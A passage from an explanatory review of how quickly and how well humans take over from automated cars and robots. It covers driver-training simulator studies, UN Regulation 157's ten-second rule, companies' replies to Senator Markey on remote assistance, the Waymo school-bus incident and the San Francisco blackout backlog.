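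Novices were also the most confident in their interventions. Their average rating was 7.0 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for experienced people and 4.2 for intermediates, although only 19 of the 27 people gave usable ratings. An employer therefore shouldn't rely on operators' confidence to decide who is ready to work alone.

Most people, especially novices, preferred the robot to ask for help. Experienced people tended to prefer deciding for themselves when to step in, although the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Requests for help could stop novices from stepping in too soon, provided the robot can detect when it is stuck.

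### Practice without training

Drivers who simply get used to automation may learn to handle the car better while paying less attention to the road. In *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers' Behaviour*, Large, Burnett and colleagues had 49 people make a simulated commute on five consecutive days, with a Level 3 car driving part of the way. Members of the same team later reported that on the first day, people's steering and speed were unsteady for the ten seconds after they took over. Their control improved over the week, with a significant gain between the first and second drives.

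Over the same week, the drivers made less effort to check their surroundings and continued their other activities for longer. Nothing had gone wrong when they skipped the checks, so they had no reason to think the checks mattered. Measuring only steering would have made all of this look like improvement.

### Teaching drivers to check first

Shaw, Large and Burnett (2020), in *Driver Training for Future Automated Vehicles*, designed a routine called CHAT ("check, assess, takeover") to counter this habit. Drivers check themselves, the mirrors, the blind spot and any hazards, then assess their position and what to do next, and only then take the controls. Eleven people learned the routine from a 15-minute narrated presentation, and thirteen spent the same time reading a manual based on one for a car already on sale.

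After a short practice drive, each person let the simulated car drive for about ten minutes while they occupied themselves with whatever they had brought. The car then gave them 60 seconds to prepare and a 10-second countdown.

| Average per driver, unless stated | CHAT | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror checks during automation and handover | 47 | 16.8 |
| Time from the warning to the first look at the road | 7.3 s | 21.3 s |
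| Further time before they stopped their activity | 1.8 s | 11.2 s |
| Drivers who noticed a car following too closely | 10 of 11 | 3 of 13 |
| Time spent preparing to change lanes | 4.3 s | 2.3 s |

These are large differences for 15 minutes of training. The mirror checks are the weakest evidence, since the presentation had just told people to check their mirrors. Noticing the car behind is better evidence, because it shows that people took in what they saw in the mirrors. The training did not measurably change how well people drove after the handover, but it wasn't meant to teach that.

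The 14 seconds saved before the first look won't carry over to an emergency. People who had read the manual could wait because they had a minute, and they would probably have hurried with only seven seconds. The trained drivers also took two seconds longer to prepare for a lane change, which was sensible on a busy road but could use up much of a short time budget. Drivers might need a shorter routine for urgent requests.

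Shaw and colleagues tested people straight after the training, so it is not known whether the habit would last through a month of uneventful commuting. The five-day study gives reason to doubt that it would. Skills also fade when people don't use them, as Bainbridge argued, and a takeover routine may go unused for months.

A simpler form of preparation is to have drivers read about takeover requests or practise one. In a simulator comparison, this helped more with the first takeover than with the next, presumably because unprepared drivers learned much of the same from their first. Unprepared drivers also trusted the automation most. Practising once could be worthwhile for car owners, since their first real takeover might be urgent.

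Evidence about training remote operators is more limited. People who used humanoid robots to flip a crate got faster with practice, and so did the viewers in Mutzenich's study, but each improvement was measured within a single experiment. These results don't show how much people would remember weeks later or whether they could apply what they learned to a different robot.

### Which experience helps someone who has just arrived

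An operator who takes over with no experience of the current scene may still have plenty of experience with the task, the robot, the interface or the place.

| Experience with | What it could save | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The task, such as driving | Time spent finding and interpreting what matters | Wright and colleagues found faster recovery in middle-aged drivers |
| The robot | Time spent guessing the cause, and needless help | Jiang and colleagues found better-aimed help, from only five experienced people |
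| The interface | Time spent finding a camera or entering a command | People in Karlsruhe got faster, but saw the same streets again |
| The place | Time spent finding out what is normal there | Apparently untested |

Experience with the robot can probably save the most time when the robot can't explain its failure, as in the slowest of Scholtz's cases, because someone who knows its usual faults could guess some of the causes. When the robot is working normally and only needs a decision about traffic, experience with the task should matter more.

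In the tunnel study, the intermediates knew about robots but were new to this system. They waited much as the experienced group did but often aimed their waypoints badly. This suggests that general knowledge may be enough to judge when a robot needs help, but that choosing the right help takes knowledge of that robot. The groups don't cleanly separate the two kinds of knowledge, because a person could count as experienced through either the simulator or a background in robotics. Everyone had also watched the robot from the start, so the study doesn't measure how fast they would have understood a scene they had just joined.

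A company could build local knowledge cheaply by sending calls from each district to the same few operators, who would learn, for example, whether a closed gate reopens in the morning.

### When expertise misleads

A familiar solution can keep experienced people from seeing a better one. In a 2008 study, Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet gave strong chess players a position they could win with a well-known sequence of moves or with a shorter, less familiar one. Players who found the well-known sequence often missed the shorter one. They said they were looking for something better, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the solution they already had.

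Experienced operators could misdiagnose a fault that resembles a common one. If a robot usually stops because of leaves on its wheel, an experienced operator may reverse it two or three times before considering a failed motor. A novice who doesn't expect a particular cause might read the error message first. A software update can also make experience misleading. Someone who has learned to give a stuck robot 20 seconds to free itself will wait 15 seconds too long if the new version stops trying after five.

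In 2009, Klein and Daniel Kahneman, who was known for studying errors of intuition, agreed that experts' intuition deserves trust when the situation has reliable patterns and the person has had enough practice with good feedback to learn them. Remote operators may get plenty of practice but poor feedback. An operator who clears a robot to continue and moves on to the next call may never find out that it got stuck again round the corner, and could get faster over months while repeating the same mistake. Showing operators what each robot did in the minute after they let it go would give them a chance to learn.

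## Vehicles and robots in service, and the time limits set by rules

Companies that run automated vehicles keep logs that could show how long people take to help on real roads and how often they make mistakes, but the companies publish very little of this data. Most of the public evidence comes from early test reports, letters to a US senator and investigations of incidents. It covers people's response times better than their understanding of the situation.

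### Test drivers in California

In the first years of automated-car testing in California, the state required companies to report how long the test driver took to resume manual control when the automation disengaged. *Automated Vehicle Disengagement Reaction Time Compared to Human Brake Reaction Time* (2019) analysed the times from 2015 to 2017. Favarò, Eurich and Rizvi used records from 2014 to 2017 to estimate expected response times and look for effects of trust and experience.

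The times averaged roughly 0.8 seconds in the first reports, only slightly longer than the distracted drivers in Gold's study needed just to look at the road.

Test drivers' responses are a poor guide to how the owner of a Level 3 car will respond. A test driver's job is to watch the road and be ready to take the wheel, whereas an owner could be watching a film when a takeover request comes. Test drivers also get far more practice than owners. Between September 2014 and November 2016, twelve companies reported 5,328 disengagements in about 1.12 million miles, or one every 210 miles.

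Takeover time is also harder to measure than in a simulator, because some test drivers stepped in before any alert when they disliked what the car was doing, so there was no request to measure from. The records are good evidence that an attentive person can reach the controls in about a second. They contain nothing about what the driver had understood by then, although someone who has been watching the road probably understands a good deal.

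### The ten-second rule

UN Regulation 157 sets the best-known time limit for Level 3 cars. It covers automated lane keeping on motorways and similar roads, and came into force on 22 January 2021, according to the United Nations. It originally applied at speeds up to 60 km/h. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* lists amendments from January 2023 that raised the maximum to 130 km/h and added rules for lane changes.

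The regulation's term for a takeover request is a "transition demand". After issuing one, the car must keep driving and strengthen the warning within four seconds. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, which normally means slowing to a stop. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before starting the manoeuvre, unless the car or its automation has a severe failure.

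The car must therefore normally wait at least ten seconds for the driver to take over, and it stays in control if the driver hasn't done so by then. At 130 km/h, it travels about 361 metres in those ten seconds. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², the usual limit for this manoeuvre, it needs another 9 seconds and 163 metres to stop. A driver who looks up after twelve seconds can still take over, but the car will already be braking on the motorway.

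Ten seconds is within the 5 to 15 seconds that researchers have recommended, and is longer than Samuel's young drivers needed to anticipate latent hazards. But some people in the UK government's simulator tests took more than ten seconds, and steadying the car can take longer still. The limit seems reasonable where stopping is safe, but less so on a fast road with no hard shoulder, where a stationary car is itself a hazard.

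To limit distraction, the regulation also requires the car to switch off anything unrelated to driving on its built-in screens when it issues a transition demand. The car can't switch off a phone in the driver's hand, and people in the UK tests found a phone harder to put down than a magazine.

Other rules deal with time differently. The UN's newer regulation on automated driving systems covers more than lane keeping and relies more on the manufacturer's argument that the system is safe. Germany has allowed remote driving on public roads since 1 December 2025, under a trial ordinance. When a vehicle is driven remotely for the whole journey, there is a takeover to time only if one driver relieves another.

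### Few Level 3 cars, and no published times

Few people have driven a Level 3 car. Honda leased 100 of them in Japan from 2021, and Mercedes-Benz and BMW later offered Level 3 systems in Germany. Mercedes-Benz left its system out of the updated S-Class in early 2026. China approved its first two Level 3 models in December 2025, for use on limited stretches of road.

Regulation 157 requires cars to record when they issue a transition demand and when the system switches off, so data on ordinary owners' takeover times should exist, but carmakers don't seem to have published it. Until they do, the simulator experiments remain the best evidence about occupied cars.

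### What seven companies told a senator

A robotaxi has nobody in the driving seat, so its software requests help from a remote assistant in ambiguous situations. Waymo runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. According to its *Advice, not control* (2026), assistants do not continuously watch any vehicle, and they return to a shared pool after answering a request. Most requests therefore probably reach an assistant who has not been following the vehicle.

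In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about this work, including the average and worst-case times from a vehicle's request until a person begins to deal with it, and from the person's intervention until the vehicle acts. The table combines the companies' letters with later correspondence in his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026).

| Company | One-way transmission delay | Time for a person to respond |
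|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | Not given |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst | Not given |
| Motional | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | Tracked but not given |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not given |
| Tesla | Not given | Not given |
| Waymo | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms from abroad (medians) | "A matter of seconds" on average, from request to advice |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | Not given |

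Most of the companies gave Markey their transmission delay, the time a picture or message takes to cross the network, which was not what he had asked for. Waymo said in its reply that this delay is separate from the time needed to assign a request, review it and respond. Markey's office still concluded that "response times" vary significantly across the industry, although nearly all the figures it obtained are transmission delays.

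These delays are small compared with the time people need to think. Mutzenich's viewers took almost six seconds to choose a direction, so the extra 100 milliseconds from Waymo's overseas centres would add less than 2% to that time. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established how long a delay would be dangerous for remote assistance.

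The delay matters more at Tesla, whose operators may drive a car directly as a last resort. They have to start from a standstill and can't exceed 10 mph. At that speed, a car moves about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, which is enough to hit something that still looks out of reach to the operator. Tesla did not tell Markey how long its delay is.

Waymo has a more limited tool that can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but by February 2026 it had used this only in training. Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the distinction between assistants and drivers matters less than whether the robotaxi and its assistant are acceptably safe together. That seems right, and transmission delay alone isn't enough to judge whether they are.

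### Answering, understanding and resolving

A stopped vehicle may wait for someone to answer, for that person to understand the scene, and for the problem to be resolved. Waymo's "matter of seconds" covers the time from the request to the advice. This includes the first two waits and the time to enter a response, but not the time the car then takes to get moving.

Waymo's average of "a matter of seconds" could mean five seconds or fifty. The desk experiments at DLR and in Karlsruhe produced averages of 28 to 51 seconds after the assistant accepted a request, which also fit that description. Waymo's average includes simple jobs, such as checking whether a car is occupied or clean, as well as suggesting a path round an obstacle. Its assistants train for each type of request and must pass a test before handling it, so they may well be faster than people in an experiment.

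An average can also make it hard to see the waits that matter most. If assistants answer 990 requests in 5 seconds each and leave ten cars waiting for ten minutes, the average wait is only about 11 seconds.

Waymo adds that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an assistant answers. If the average covers only requests that received advice, it omits cars that waited a while and then resolved the request on their own. That omission could make assistants look faster than they are, or slower if the remaining requests are the hardest.

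The mix of requests also changes over time. According to Motional's reply, unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but about 6% by early 2026, because its cars had become better at getting around them. If an obstacle took 20 seconds to deal with and any other problem took 60, the average would rise from 24 seconds to about 58, even though nobody had become slower and the cars had improved.

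Waymo assesses its assistants on correctness and handling time, and Motional tracks how long it takes to connect and to resolve a request. Neither company gave Markey the results. None of the seven companies described a way to measure when an assistant has understood the scene. Correctness is the closest substitute, but an assistant can be right by luck, especially when the question has only two answers.

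A company may need to respond to its vehicle less urgently than a Level 3 driver would. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, explains that if nobody responds, Aurora's truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. The truck doesn't need a person's help to avoid a collision in the next few seconds, though it may still need someone to recognise something it has misread.

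### A wrong answer about a school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped, as the law requires, and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without hurting anyone.

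This account comes from NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which doesn't give the time between the question and the answer. At least one other car passed the bus in that interval. Knowing the time would help show whether the assistant rushed or looked carefully and still got it wrong.

The task should have been among the easiest in remote assistance, because the car was stationary, the question was narrow, and the answer didn't depend on earlier events. Mutzenich's viewers, who also judged stopped cars, were right 92% of the time on a monitor. Cars in the lane between the Waymo and the bus may have briefly hidden the signals from the assistant, but the NTSB has not yet established a cause.

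Markey's office asks about two explanations that look unlikely: that the assistant lacked a US driving licence, or saw an outdated picture. The assistant was in Michigan, and Waymo's staff without US licences work in the Philippines. The stop arms were still out when the car drove past, so a picture a fraction of a second old should have shown them.

The case is stronger evidence about the vehicle's safeguards. Companies told Markey that their vehicles can reject unsafe advice, and a car can do that when a cyclist appears in its path. This car had requested help because its system could not identify with confidence what its sensors had detected. It therefore had less basis for rejecting the answer, and the wrong answer resolved the uncertainty that had made it stop.

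It is unclear how many similar cases involved a remote assistant. The Austin school district has documented 19 violations by Waymo cars around school buses, and schools in Atlanta recorded six more. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles for a software update in December 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, began examining whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it was complete. Software alone may have caused some of the failures, but the January case shows that a person's mistake can also undo a software fix.

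Cases that become public can't show how often assistants are wrong. School buses, unlike most vehicles, carry cameras that film drivers passing them illegally. An assistant who wrongly clears a car to pass a parked van may leave no evidence outside the company's logs. The school bus incident also involved no crash, so it would not appear in the federal crash reports to which May Mobility and Zoox referred Markey.

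### The queue in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and that a spike in these requests created a backlog and delayed responses.

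A queue can grow quickly even if every assistant works at the usual speed. Suppose 20 assistants each take 30 seconds to deal with a request, so they can handle 40 a minute. If 50 requests arrive every minute, 100 cars are waiting after ten minutes, and the next one to ask will wait two and a half minutes before anyone looks at it. The wait for an assistant has grown from almost nothing to five times the length of the task, even though assistants still understand each scene as quickly as before.

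A comment published by Stanford CIS observes that some waiting robotaxis were also blocking others, so particular cars might have to be freed first. An assistant who sees the street from only one car may approve a move that looks sensible without knowing that another stopped robotaxi is in the way. The assistant needs to understand the whole junction, and perhaps the next one.

Waymo's main remedy was to give its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also means that people check fewer crossings. The safety of the change depends on how often people caught mistakes in those checks, which Waymo has not said.

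Emergency workers had trouble reaching the company too. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, the city's dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on hold. SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority, reports that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires.

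Under AB 1777, California now gives an autonomous vehicle company two minutes to direct its vehicles away from an area after emergency officials tell it to. State regulations also require the company to answer first responders within 30 seconds. These limits cover only answering and giving instructions, so an employee could pick up the phone in 10 seconds and then spend several minutes finding out which car is blocking an ambulance.

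### What counts as a stalled car

SFCTA says that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled during the blackout. The number appears to come from a filing in which Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, and one car could account for several of those stops. Two months later, Waymo's entire fleet was only about 3,000 vehicles, spread over six cities.

The count also includes stops for ordinary reasons, such as waiting behind another stationary vehicle. It leaves out stops shorter than two minutes and treats a stop of 121 seconds the same as one of an hour, so it can't be used to work out how long a typical car was stuck.

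Waymo reported in its filing that over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on. That is consistent with SFCTA's report that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars, which would be about 4% of 1,593. Assistants didn't necessarily resolve the other 96%, though. Waymo says it can't always tell whether a car needed the help it received unless an expert reviews the stop.

The sources differ on how many cars first responders moved. Waymo knew of two that they had moved by hand during the peak of the outage. The head of the city's emergency department said city responders had to move many, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Both accounts could be true if responders moved cars without telling Waymo or did so outside the peak period.

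Waymo has not released the figures needed to answer most of these questions. At a hearing in March 2026, it declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have enough staff to respond faster. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) describes similar refusals in January.

Regulators may know more than the public does about delays in remote help. After a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, NHTSA asked the company for the time of any request for remote help and the delay involved. Those answers are blank in the public copy of Waymo's response. The NTSB has disclosed that the remote assistant called the emergency services after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb, but not how long either step took.

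### Delivery robots and humanoids

These records all concern cars and trucks. No comparable inquiry seems to have covered delivery robots, such as those of Serve Robotics in the United States or Baemin in South Korea. A useful record would start when the robot stops rather than when it sends a request for help, because a robot that fails to detect its own problem sends no request. It would also include the robots that passers-by set upright or push out of the way before an operator connects, because leaving these out would make remote help look more effective than it was.

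1X, which makes a humanoid home robot called NEO, has offered owners the option of scheduling a session in which a remote worker guides the robot through a chore it can't yet do. The worker can look around the kitchen before moving anything, so even a long delay at the start would be harmless. Times from these sessions would therefore be little help in predicting how long an unplanned takeover would take, for example when the robot has stopped with a pan of hot water in its hands and the worker has never seen the room.

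In a factory, someone nearby can often press a stop button and free the robot by hand. If the company logs only remote interventions, its records will contain the failures that nobody on the floor could fix, which probably take longer to understand than most.
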